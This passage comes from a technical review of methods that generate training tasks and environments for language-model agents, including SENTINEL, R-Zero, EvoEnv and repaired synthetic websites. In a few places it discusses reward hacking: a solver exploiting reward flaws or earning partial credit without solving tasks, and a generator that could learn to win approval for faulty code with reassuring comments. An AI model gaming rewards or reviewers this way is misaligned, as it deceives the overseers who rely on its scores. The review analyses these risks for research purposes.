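In a second experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the solver on 2,872 example attempts from the same kind of shop. This raised its score from 66.4% to 74.3%, almost as high as the original model had reached with SENTINEL. From there, further training on general tasks lowered the score to 68.1%, while training with SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. Of the 10-point difference, 6.2 points come from the decline with general tasks and 3.8 points, or about four tasks, from the improvement with SENTINEL.

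The researchers suggest that the solver trained on general tasks fell into bad habits, such as repeating the same tool call, or exploited flaws in the reward. Another possibility is that the solver had little left to learn from the general tasks, because they came from Trajectory2Task, which also supplied the fine-tuning examples. If so, new tasks might have helped whether or not they targeted its failures.

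The same doubt applies to the first experiment, which changed the generator, the timing and the targeting all at once. Trajectory2Task produced the general tasks before training started, while SENTINEL's proposer wrote new ones during training, using its own prompt and information about the solver. A better control would run SENTINEL in full but give the proposer another model's failures or randomly chosen attempts, much as Khan and colleagues replaced their student's errors with random examples. That replacement made only a small difference on tool use, so targeting may not explain most of SENTINEL's lead.

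The experiments don't show that repeated diagnosis is better than a single diagnosis, because no run stopped the analysis after the first round and trained only on the tasks from that round. In WEDGE's comparison of one round with two, the second added almost nothing for the solver trained by reinforcement learning.

Training and test used different databases, so the solver had never seen the test's customers, orders and products, but the tools and store policy were the same. The results show that the solver can serve new customers with familiar tools and rules. They don't show whether it could handle an airline or a store with different rules. All the experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model in this domain.

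### How the failures changed

In the early rounds, the controller found many cases where the solver left out a required action. For example, the solver often failed to use the calculator tool when it had to tell the customer a price difference. As these basic mistakes became less common, the controller found more violations of the store's policy. The solver might choose the right exchange but carry it out without asking the customer to confirm.

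The proposer can respond with a task in which the customer changes the request when the solver asks for confirmation. Suppose the customer first asks for a white lamp, but switches to a black one when asked to confirm. A solver that skips the question orders the white lamp and fails, so even a checker that compares only the final databases can catch the missing question. If every such customer changed their mind, the solver could learn to expect a change, so training would also need customers who confirm their original request.

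*SENTINEL* describes this shift in the failures without giving counts. The shift probably shows that the new tasks kept up with the solver as it improved. It is weaker evidence that the new tasks caused the improvement, because any effective training removes easy mistakes first and leaves the harder ones. The same analysis of the solver trained on general tasks would have helped to show whether the new tasks were the cause.

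The paper also doesn't measure how often the controller's explanations were correct. WEDGE tests each proposed weakness statistically before using it, but SENTINEL's controller relies on a language model's interpretation of a sample. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such interpretations are often wrong. It covers a different kind of learning, in which agents' weights stay fixed and the agents update their written notes, their instructions or the software around them after a failure.

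The researchers reviewed many of these updates by hand. On a corrected version of τ²-bench, between 39.0% and 53.2% of the updates overlooked the real cause of the failure or blamed something else, depending on the model and method. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so stronger models make this mistake too. The agents often passed some of the failed tasks on a second try but rarely improved on new ones. In four of five set-ups, agents given only verified material did no better on new tasks than agents given none. Learning from successful attempts helped more.

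SENTINEL's controller sees the correct actions and the scores, which Zhao and colleagues hid from these agents in their main experiments. A wrong diagnosis also does less harm in SENTINEL, because it leads to a poorly chosen practice task rather than a false rule that the agent keeps following. The solver then learns from its own successes on the new tasks. The study therefore doesn't show that SENTINEL's training fails to generalise, but the error rates it found are high enough that someone should check a sample of the controller's diagnoses by hand.

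### Penalties that people set by hand

The controller did not deal with every failure. During training, the researchers saw the solver develop bad habits that new tasks might not cure, and they changed the reward to discourage them. A successful attempt earns 1 point, and the software makes these deductions:

| Behaviour | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Changing an order without first verifying the customer's identity | 0.5 |
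| Writing a tool call in the wrong format | 0.1 |
| Repeating an identical tool call, for each repeat in a row | 0.15 |
| Writing too much, for each token over the limit | 0.0001 |

An attempt that completes the exchange but repeats a call twice and runs 1,000 tokens over the limit scores 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6.

The size of each deduction matters because GRPO compares attempts within a group. Suppose six of eight attempts fail and score 0, one succeeds properly and scores 1, and one succeeds but scores 0.5 because it didn't verify the customer's identity. The mean is about 0.19, so the attempt that skipped verification still gets an advantage of about +0.9, and the update makes its actions more likely. On a task the solver often passes, the same attempt would score below the mean, and the update would make its actions less likely.

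The controller may also miss that attempt. SENTINEL treats an attempt as a failure if its reward is below 0.5. If this threshold applies to the reward after deductions, as the paper's formulas suggest, a successful attempt that skips verification scores exactly 0.5 and counts as a success. A successful attempt with three repeated calls and a 100-token overrun would score 0.54 and also count as a success, but a fourth repeated call would make it a failure. The chosen deductions and threshold therefore affect both what the solver learns and which weaknesses are reported to the proposer. The reward may have other gaps, a problem that experiments with deliberately flawed checkers examine more directly.

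### Failures that never appear

According to its developers, SENTINEL can target only weaknesses the solver reveals during training. A rare situation may not come up between two analyses. If one task in 100 involves a particular store rule, and the system draws tasks independently, the 192 tasks between analyses have about an 85% chance of including that rule. If the rule appears in one task in 1,000, the chance falls to about 17%. For SENTINEL to target the weakness, the solver also has to fail the task, the controller has to include that failure in its sample, and the language model has to detect it while looking for recurring patterns.

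Khan and colleagues saw a related effect in mathematics. When they trained a small model on problems organised by skill, it generally improved less at skills that appeared less often in the training data. They suggest that the teacher may have more difficulty writing good problems for rare skills.

The narrower procedure in *SENTINEL*'s appendix would make the limit stricter. If each new task inherits its correct actions from a failed one, the loop can vary what customers say but can't produce a kind of exchange missing from the original pool. As with TRACE, the loop also misses any weakness the checker doesn't detect, and *SENTINEL*'s controller may even list the affected tasks as ones the solver already handles well.

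SENTINEL's developers suggest combining it with a few stress tests designed in advance. To design them, someone would have to think of weaknesses that the solver has not yet shown.

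## A language model that writes its own training environments

SENTINEL needs an existing shop, with a database, tools and tasks that people prepared. Several research groups have tried to do without such material by having the solver, or a copy of it, write the tasks. The main difficulty is finding the correct answer to each task, since no person has supplied one.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes a majority vote among the solver's own answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs a program and uses its output. In *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a second language model supplies an answer or a checker along with each task. In EvoEnv, the system from *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a program that produces tasks and scores the attempts.

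All four reward the generator for tasks that the solver passes some of the time. This signal is simpler than regret because it requires no second agent for comparison.

### A vote among the solver's answers

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model. One copy becomes the generator and writes maths problems, and the other becomes the solver. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer. If p is the share of the ten answers that match it, the generator's reward is

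reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Suppose six of the ten answers are 12. The reference answer is then 12, and the reward before the penalty is 0.8. Five matching answers would earn 1, and ten would earn 0.

After five training steps, R-Zero's generator writes 8,000 problems. The solver attempts each one ten times, and R-Zero keeps the problems for which three to seven of the answers match. The solver then trains on these with GRPO, and the next round begins. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), a paper on a related method, points out that people set this range by hand and that every candidate problem requires solver attempts. In R-Zero, choosing the problems takes 80,000 attempts per round.

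Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Training on problems from an untrained generator raised it only to 45.0, so most of the gain came from adapting the generator to the solver.

As in SwS, the most common answer may be wrong. R-Zero makes the vote less reliable because it favours problems on which the solver's answers disagree and discards those on which nearly all match. Huang and colleagues measured the effect by having a stronger language model check samples of the reference answers. They also tried using a single model as both generator and solver.

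| Round | Correct reference answers, two models | Average maths score | Correct reference answers, one model | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The score for round 3 is slightly lower here than in the paper's main results. In a separate check, the share of reference answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Judges probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which may explain part of the fall.

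Wrong reference answers don't fully explain why the scores eventually dropped. A smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its reference answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached its best score when fewer than half of its reference answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and strengthen its biases.

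### The output of a program

In *Absolute Zero*, a single model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and Python runs the program. Suppose the program returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the input is 4, 9, 9, 1. Python returns 4. This gives two possible tasks:

- Predict the output from the program and the input.
- Find an input that makes the program return 4. The checker runs the program on the solver's input, so any input that works is correct.

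In a third kind of task, the solver receives some inputs and outputs with a short description and must write a program that maps the inputs to the outputs. The checker tests the program on further examples.

The system accepts a program only if it runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. The generator's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate, or 0 if the solver always passes or always fails. The process began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

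This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Training the model to write better tasks contributed little of the benefit. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.4 when trained only in the solver role, compared with 46.8 when trained in both roles.

The reference answers are reliable because each question is about what the program does. The problems Zhao, Wu and colleagues found were with the quality of the tasks. When they asked the model to build harder programs from earlier ones, it often wrote a program that just returned an earlier program's result. When they drew the generator's examples mainly from recent programs, they saw signs of collapse. Some programs also contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing these lowered performance on the generated tasks, so they left the variables in, on the theory that the solver still reasons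 usefully when it can see the answer.

### An answer from another language model

GenEnv trains agents that use tools. A second language model, the *simulator*, writes each task, including the situation, the tools, the goal and a way to score the attempt, which may be a reference answer or a small checking program. The simulator gets its highest reward when the agent passes half of the tasks in a batch. It then trains on its own earlier tasks, with more weight on those that earned higher rewards.

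Training with GenEnv raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. GenEnv adds its own tasks to an existing dataset, so this gain includes the effect of that dataset. On function-calling validation tasks, GenEnv did 12.3% better than a version whose simulator wrote new tasks but was not trained.

Nothing outside the simulator checks its reference answers. If an agent completes every task in a batch correctly but half of the reference answers are wrong, the agent's measured pass rate is 50% and the simulator earns the maximum reward. Guo and colleagues show that the agent's pass rate settled near 50% as intended, but their main experiments don't measure how often the reference answers were correct.

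### EvoEnv and its sorting example

EvoEnv, which researchers at Tencent released in May 2026, uses one model as both generator and solver. The generator writes an environment as a Python program. Once EvoEnv accepts the program, the code stays fixed, or *frozen*, and can produce any number of tasks.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a short program for sorting numbers. The table uses invented numbers to show what the program would do at a difficulty of 5.

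| Part | What the code does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Draws five random numbers from 0 to 99 | 42, 7, 93, 7, 58 |
| Reference answer | Sorts them with Python's built-in function | 7, 7, 42, 58, 93 |
| Prompt | Writes the question for the solver | Sort: 42 7 93 7 58 |
| Scorer | Converts the response to a list and compares it with the reference answer | 1 if they match, otherwise 0 |

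The solver sees only the prompt, and it scores 0 if it leaves out one of the 7s. At difficulty 50, the same program produces a list of 50 numbers.

Even an example this short can have a mismatch between the question and its checker. The prompt doesn't specify ascending or descending order. The scorer also can't parse commas, so a correct answer written as "7, 7, 42, 58, 93" would score 0.

### Why the code is easier than the task

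A model can write this program even if it can't reliably sort a long list itself. The program only has to call a sorting function, which a computer runs without mistakes. The solver has to work through the list in words, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If a task takes 100 steps and the solver gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets the whole task right only about 37% of the time.

Other tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, the solver might have to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. The program picks the solution first, adds it up to get the target, and then mixes in other numbers. A list of 12 numbers has 4,095 possible selections, but checking one only requires adding up its numbers. The scorer accepts any selection with the right total, as long as no number is used more often than it appears in the list.

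Shi and colleagues call this gap "solve–verify asymmetry". They argue that it keeps the reward informative as the solver improves, and increasing the size of an environment's tasks can often make it harder. For sorting and similar tasks, the gap exists only if the solver can't run code, since it could otherwise call the same function. The method also requires tasks that a short program can score, and the researchers don't claim that it works for open-ended judgements or interactive tool use.

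### Five mechanical checks

EvoEnv starts with ten environments that people chose, covering sorting, graphs, number games and similar problems. The generator sees existing environments as examples and writes 128 candidates per training step. Each candidate goes through five checks:

1. The code is readable Python and contains the required parts.
2. It can generate tasks, write prompts, read responses and score them at several difficulties.
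3. The same seed always gives the same task and reference answer.
4. Different seeds and difficulties give different tasks.
5. The scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered, malformed or wrongly typed ones, and the code that reads responses doesn't reveal the hidden answer.

EvoEnv runs the code in an isolated process with a time limit, because it can't assume that code written by the model is safe.

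A program can pass all five checks and still be wrong. Suppose the prompt asks for the smallest number first, but the code sorts from largest to smallest. The program runs, behaves consistently, produces varied tasks and accepts its own reference answers, but it gives a score of 0 to a solver that follows the instructions.

### Three reviews by the same model

To catch such errors, the model reviews each candidate that passes the mechanical checks. It receives the source code, some generated tasks with their reference answers, and examples of how the scorer treats different responses. It then works through a task to see whether the code's calculation matches the prompt. The model does this three times, and a single rejection keeps the environment out of training.

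Shi and colleagues tested the reviews on 79 environments that had passed all five mechanical checks. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, judged 35 of them faulty. The table compares its verdicts with those of the 4-billion-parameter reviewer under four rules.

| Reject if | Faulty environments rejected | Sound environments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A single review finds a fault | 12 of 35 | 4 of 44 |
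| At least two of three reviews do | 11 of 35 | 3 of 44 |
| Any of three reviews does | 30 of 34 | 5 of 45 |
| All three reviews do | 7 of 35 | 1 of 44 |

(The published counts for the third rule imply 34 faulty environments instead of 35.) EvoEnv's rule works far better than a single review, which missed about two thirds of the faults. Of the 44 environments that would still have passed, GPT-5.4 classified four (9%) as faulty. The reviewer was weakest at detecting code that used a value not mentioned in the prompt. It also missed errors in data creation, such as a program that randomly removed links from a network that had to stay connected.

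GPT-5.4 reviewed each environment only once and makes mistakes too, so the audit measures agreement with a stronger model and not correctness itself.

### Why the reviews don't affect the generator's reward

The generator's reward depends on the mechanical checks, the difficulty of the tasks and their novelty. The reviews determine only whether an environment enters training. If approval also earned a reward, the generator could learn to get incorrect code approved, for example by adding reassuring comments.

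The disadvantage is that the generator receives as much reward for a faulty environment as for a sound one with the same measured difficulty and novelty. The reward therefore doesn't directly discourage faults that only a review would catch. Reviews still influence the generator indirectly, because accepted environments can later become examples in its prompt.

### Measuring difficulty with eight attempts

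The solver then attempts eight tasks from the environment, once each. EvoEnv rejects the environment if the solver passes all eight or none. The generator's difficulty reward peaks at a pass rate of 30%, so with eight attempts it is highest when the solver passes two, or 25%. Shi and colleagues aim below 50% because an environment that the solver passes half the time may soon become too easy.

Eight attempts give a rough estimate. A task is rejected if all eight succeed or all fail. A GRPO group with either result also gives the solver no training signal.

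| True pass rate | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 90% | 43% |

An environment with a true pass rate of 5% is solvable, but EvoEnv rejects it about two thirds of the time. The immediate loss is small because the solver would learn little from such tasks under GRPO. But the environment might have become useful after a little more training, and EvoEnv doesn't retest rejected environments. The filter therefore tends to exclude the solver's weakest skills.

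The difficulty test can also accept an environment because of its faults. Suppose the solver can do every task in an environment, but the reference answer is wrong for a quarter of them. If all the reference answers were correct, the test would reject the environment as too easy. With the wrong answers, the measured pass rate is about 75%, and the test accepts the environment about 90% of the time.

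Shi and colleagues argue that this test removes the faulty environments that the reviews miss. Like the difficulty filter in SwS, it catches reference answers that are always wrong, but it often accepts environments whose answers are only sometimes wrong.

### Keeping the environments varied

Without a novelty test, the generator could keep rewriting the first environment that worked. EvoEnv uses a separate, fixed model to measure how closely a candidate's prompt and code resemble those of earlier accepted environments. It finds the closest match for the prompt and for the code, averages the two similarities, and rejects the candidate if the result is 0.80 or more. Comparing both helps catch candidates that change only the prompt or only the code.

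The generator also earns a novelty bonus, calculated by subtracting the similarity from 1 and multiplying the result by a weight between 2 and 5. The weight rises when recent environments are too alike. A candidate with a similarity of 0.7 earns a bonus of 0.6 to 1.5, while perfect difficulty earns 1, so novelty can add more to the reward than difficulty.

In a run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, EvoEnv accepted 840 new environments in 100 steps, or about one in 15 candidates if the generator wrote the full 128 at each step. The share of candidates that passed the stages up to the difficulty test rose from 42.4% in the first ten steps to 63.0% in the last ten. The tests for novelty and duplicates presumably removed most of the candidates that passed those stages but were not accepted.

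The pass rates just before and just after the reviews were nearly the same, at about 53% early in training and 74% late. If each rate counts the candidates that had passed every stage up to that point, the reviews rejected almost no candidates in this run. That would be hard to reconcile with the audit, in which the same rule rejected 35 of 79 environments.

The accepted environments are less varied than their number suggests. About 68% involve number theory, and many seem to combine the same few concepts. For example, PrimeGCDChain combines a sequence of numbers with conditions on primes and common divisors.

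### Results on models that were already strong

Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps with each of several methods. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks in maths, science and programming. "Public problems" are about 17,000 existing maths problems, and "hand-made environments" are those from RLVE.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
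|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Public problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Hand-made environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three. It raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already strong for its size, from 72.4 to 74.8, while training on public problems or hand-made environments lowered that model's score.

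The 2.4-point gain is not very secure, because much of it came from three of the eight benchmarks, which were each run only once. On the other five, which were averaged over 16 runs, the gain was about 1.5 points. On the same five, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 3.6 points and Nemotron-Cascade-8B gained 2.3. The researchers don't report how much the results vary when they repeat the training.

Shi and colleagues attribute the poor results of the other methods to fixed tasks that had become too easy or no longer suited the model. Tasks that are too easy would explain a lack of progress, but not a fall of 7.6 points on public problems. Training on the fixed tasks may have narrowed what the model could do or made it forget other skills. The comparison with hand-made environments is also hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues designed RLVE to adjust its difficulty during training, but Shi and colleagues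 describe their version as fixed and don't explain whether it still adjusted difficulty.

In an ablation with Qwen3-4B-Thinking on seven of the benchmarks, removing the generator's rewards for validity and difficulty cut the gain from 2.4 points to 0.5, and removing its novelty bonus cut it to 0.6. The researchers did not test EvoEnv without the reviews, so the effect of the reviews on the final scores is unknown.

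### Frozen code can still be wrong

According to Shi and colleagues, the solver can't close the gap between solving and checking by gaming the checker, because the checker is frozen code. Their claim holds for the problem that affects R-Zero, where a wrong answer can become the reference answer if the solver starts giving it more often. In EvoEnv, the solver's answers don't affect the code.

But freezing a checker also preserves its mistakes. Suppose an environment asks for the shortest route between two points, but its scorer checks only that the route connects them. The solver can get full reward for any connecting route, so GRPO gives it no incentive to find the shortest. The fifth mechanical check could miss this if its altered answers are all routes that don't connect the points. EvoEnv limits the damage by retiring an environment after five passes, but the retired environment can become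 an example for the generator, which may copy the fault.

Another risk of using one model as author, reviewer and solver is that it may miss mistakes it makes consistently. If the model always takes "between 1 and 10" to exclude 10, it may write code that leaves out 10, approve the code in all three reviews, and give matching answers as the solver. Training would then reinforce the misunderstanding. Repeated reviews help only with occasional oversights.

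Such shared mistakes seem to be a minority, since the small model in the audit rejected most of the environments that GPT-5.4 considered faulty. But if 9% of the 840 accepted environments were faulty, that would be about 76 environments. The true number could be quite different, because the audit used environments from earlier runs. Experiments with deliberately flawed checkers also show that the harm a faulty checker does depends on the kind of fault.

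Tests with independent checkers provide the best evidence that the faults did not dominate training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 80.4% on 50 of RLVE's hand-made environments, none of which were used in training. The model also improved on most of the public benchmarks.

### Pass rates without a diagnosis

EvoEnv responds to how often the solver fails, but not to why it fails. If the solver fails at sorting because it leaves out repeated numbers, a system like TRACE could describe that mistake and create lists with many repeats. EvoEnv records only the pass rate, and its generator is given examples of environments, not of the solver's mistakes. The next environment might be about prime numbers, or it might make sorting harder by lengthening the list without adding more repeats.

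EvoEnv is therefore a weaker form of failure-driven generation than TRACE or SENTINEL. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether giving the generator a description of the solver's mistakes would improve training.

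## How many machine-written environments work

EvoEnv checks short programs that pose puzzles. A simulated website has many more parts that must be consistent with each other, and when they aren't, a task can be impossible. Failing an impossible task isn't evidence of a weakness in the solver, but a failure-driven system may treat it as one.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, give the example of a shopping site that a language model wrote. The task is to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages look plausible, but the site has four faults:

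- No working link leads to the cart.
- The product list gives the mouse's price as $24.99, and the mouse's own page gives it as $34.99.
- The "Add to cart" button changes the page but doesn't add anything to the cart in the database.
- The checker looks for an order marked "placed", but no button on the site can place one.

Suppose a system like SENTINEL trained a solver on this site. Rollouts would keep ending without an order, so the controller would report a weakness at checkout and request more checkout tasks. The solver would fail those too, and the weakness would keep its high priority however good the solver became. A system that allocates new tasks by failure rate, as SwS does, would generate the most tasks for the most broken part of the site. A difficulty filter would keep these tasks out of training, but the system would already have used compute to write and test them.

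Two other papers guard against this mistake during diagnosis. *ProbeAgent* (2026) counts a failure only if it occurs on a validated task with a reference solution. *HERA* (2026) also reviews the rollouts to rule out faulty tasks, runtime errors and ambiguous scoring. If a batch of new tasks has unresolved problems, HERA revises and retests it.

### Defects in 500 websites

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 500 websites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government. Each has 15 to 30 pages and a database, and together they have 6,842 tasks. A program tested whether each task was possible by trying the available actions from the starting page and looking for a sequence that satisfied the checker within a fixed number of steps. It found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

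The researchers sort the defects into four kinds:

- Structural: the checkout link leads to a page that doesn't exist.
- Semantic: a price field contains "TBD".
- Consistency: a product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page.
- Feasibility: nobody can click the "Add to cart" button.

The average site had 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 blocked a task. Semantic and structural defects were the most common. Feasibility defects were rarer but the most likely to make a task impossible.

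The table compares several ways of finding and repairing the defects.

| Method | Tasks with a working route | Tasks that people completed | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% | – |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0.5 |
| One GPT-4 review | 70.4% | 54.3% | 12 |
| Five reviews and a majority vote | 79.6% | 69.1% | 35 |
| AutoGen, a general multi-agent system | 88.7% | 89.2% | 28 |
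| Full verification | 94.8% | 91.4% | 18 |

The fixed rules test whether every page is reachable, every link has a target and every database value has the right type. On 80 sites where the researchers labelled 1,286 defects by hand, 96% of the rules' reports were correct, but the rules found only 39% of the defects. Confirming that a button exists, for example, doesn't establish that pressing it saves the right item. People also completed fewer tasks after the rule-based repairs than before, which the researchers note but don't explain.

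The single GPT-4 review found 67% of the defects, but more than a fifth of its reports were false, and some of its repairs changed working parts of a site. It also left an average of 2.7 blocking defects per site.

### Repairing a site before training

The full method works in five steps:

1. Software converts the site into a list of pages, links, database records, tasks and actions that may change the database, then applies the fixed rules.
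2. Four GPT-4 reviewers each examine one aspect: page structure, content, consistency between pages, and whether each task is possible.
3. A defect in one area triggers a targeted check in another. If two pages disagree about a price, for example, the feasibility reviewer looks again at the tasks that depend on it.
4. The system repairs the defects in order, starting with those that cause others.
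5. It rechecks the pages and tasks around each repair, then repeats the process.

On the shopping site, the system added the cart page, used the database price of $24.99 everywhere, made the cart button save the item, and added a way to place the order. Across all the sites, three rounds of repair raised the share of tasks with a working route to 90.7%.

The targeted checks matter more than the amount of reviewing. A version of the method that uses fewer tokens, about as many as the single GPT-4 review, produced working routes for 87.4% of tasks, compared with 70.4% for the single review.

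The 94.8% figure needs an independent check because the same route test guides the repairs, so repaired tasks could pass the test while still having defects it can't detect. A separately written search program found routes for 92.9% of a sample of 720 tasks, and the researchers confirmed 91.7% of a smaller sample by replaying the routes, so the improvement seems real. But the reviewers missed about 13% of the hand-labelled defects, or roughly two per site.

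### Training on raw and repaired sites

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network, with fewer than 10 million parameters, using Proximal Policy Optimization, the older update rule that GRPO simplifies. They tested it on three existing benchmarks for web tasks without further training.

| Training sites | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired, reward only for completing the task | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
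| Repaired, with partial credit for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The second row comes closest to isolating the effect of the repairs. They added 7.6 percentage points on WebShop and 9.6 on MiniWoB++. The gain on WebArena was about four tasks out of 180, within the margin of error.

Repair also roughly doubled the number of tasks the solver could complete. Discarding every task without a working route and training on the rest would be simpler, but no run tested this. The comparison therefore shows that broken tasks are harmful, but not that repairing them is better than discarding them.

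The researchers put individual defects back into repaired sites and trained again to find out which defects do the most harm. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and impossible completion conditions caused the largest drops in success. Semantic defects were more common but often did little damage, so the number of defects in a site is a poor guide to its value for training.

The harm could be different for a language model trained with GRPO, where a task that always scores 0 has no effect on the update. But with partial credit, attempts at an impossible task can receive different scores, and the solver may learn to take steps that earn points without leading to a solution.

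The paper's method for explaining failures would also suit a failure-driven system. It first checks whether the task has a working route, then whether the site mishandled a database change, then whether the solver earned high partial credit without finishing. It attributes the failure to the solver only if none of these applies. On raw sites, environment faults caused a large share of the failures. After repair, most failures were solver errors, such as choosing the wrong product.

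### A thousand applications with databases

Agent World Model, which supplied the untargeted environments in TRACE's experiments, tries to avoid impossible tasks by writing the tasks first and then building an application that supports them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used it to produce 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. People supplied a list of 100 popular websites, and GPT-5 wrote the rest in this order:

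1. Scenarios. The model invents applications similar to the examples. Filters remove near-duplicates and sites that people mainly read, such as news sites.
2. Tasks. It writes ten specific requests for each application.
3. Database. It designs tables to support the requests. A request to cancel an order, for instance, requires a table of orders with a status for each.
4. Data. It fills the tables so that every request is possible from the start. A request to change a product's stock level requires a product with some stock.
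5. Tools. It lists the operations that the requests need, then writes the code. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
6. Checkers. For each task it writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt.

The pipeline runs the generated database, data and tool code. If something crashes, a language model summarises the error, and GPT-5 tries again with that summary, up to five times. To save money, Wang and colleagues accepted a database or its data if fewer than 10% of the parts failed, but the application had to start and respond.

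This process finds code that crashes but misses code that runs and does the wrong thing. In a review of 100 environments, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83%. Many bugs affected only unusual inputs, and the two models judged 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively, to be blocked. During training, only about 4% of rollouts ran into an environment error.

The three solvers never completed 24% to 28% of their training tasks. If the training tasks were blocked as often as the reviewed ones, roughly 40% to 60% of those never solved would be impossible. Wang and colleagues present the unsolved tasks as evidence that the training tasks are challenging. Agent World Model doesn't generate tasks from failures, but a system that did so from these results could spend about half its effort on faults in the software.

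The reward only partly accounts for such faults. GPT-5 reads the checker's findings and the whole rollout, then labels the rollout "completed", "partially completed", "agent error" or "environment error". The "environment error" label would help with diagnosis, but it gets a reward of 0, the same as "agent error".

### Results on benchmarks it was not built for

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the environments. They tested the models on three benchmarks that they had not used to generate the environments: BFCLv3, which mainly tests individual tool calls; a corrected version of τ²-bench; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

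| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| Same tasks, with GPT-5 inventing the tools' responses | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| EnvScaler | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| Agent World Model | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

The other two models also improved on all three benchmarks, by between half a point and almost ten points. This is good evidence that some of what the solvers learned carries over to software from other sources. However, the improvement was largest on simple tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and only 1.1 on those that needed the most.

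Training also lowered the same model's score on the part of BFCLv3 that tests resistance to hallucination, from 76.4 to 70.8. No generated task called for a refusal, and the reward penalised answers without a tool call.

EnvScaler, which also generates environments as code, complicates the argument for validity. The two reviewing models judged 57% and 47% of its tasks to be blocked, yet EnvScaler beat Agent World Model on τ²-bench. EnvScaler builds its environments from existing tasks, which Wang and colleagues suggest may overlap with that benchmark. It also trains by imitation before reinforcement learning. Relevant practice may therefore make up for many broken tasks on one benchmark, but EnvScaler lowered the model's scores on the other two.

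Training the 4-billion-parameter model on ten environments severely reduced its performance, while using 100 improved it and using 526 improved it further.

### Making each task harder, easier or different

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver's results to decide how to rewrite a task. The solver processes files or repairs programs by typing commands in a terminal. Each task has an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests and a container, which holds the software the task needs. A language model rewrites all of these together, because if only the instruction changed, the tests would still check the old task.

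Envs-FORGE first measures the solver's pass rate on the original task and then considers six kinds of rewrite. Each makes the task harder, easier or merely different, and either keeps to the same skills or moves to neighbouring ones. For each option it calculates

expected pass rate = current pass rate + shift × scope

score = exp(−(expected pass rate − 0.5)² / 0.08)

The shift is −0.25 for a harder task, +0.25 for an easier one and 0 for a different one. The scope is 1 for the same skills and 0.65 for neighbouring ones. The score is highest at an expected pass rate of 50%. Wu and colleagues chose the shifts in advance and describe them as a way to rank the options, without claiming that every rewrite changes the pass rate by that amount.

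One task, merging contact lists from three files, had a 100% pass rate. Envs-FORGE made it harder by requiring a fixed order and exact rules for missing values. For a chess task with a 53% pass rate, it substituted a different game with a different illegal move.

A third task required the solver to install a program as a system service, manage its logs and detect repeated restarts. The solver never passed, so Envs-FORGE wrote an easier task that keeps the log analysis, using fixed log files, but removes the installation. If the solver failed because of the installation, the new task gives it no practice in that skill. The rule uses only the pass rate, which doesn't show which part caused the failure or whether the task was hard or broken.

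A new task enters training only if its reference solution passes its tests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this check shows only that the parts of the task are consistent with each other. As in EvoEnv, a task can still pass if its solution and tests share a misunderstanding.

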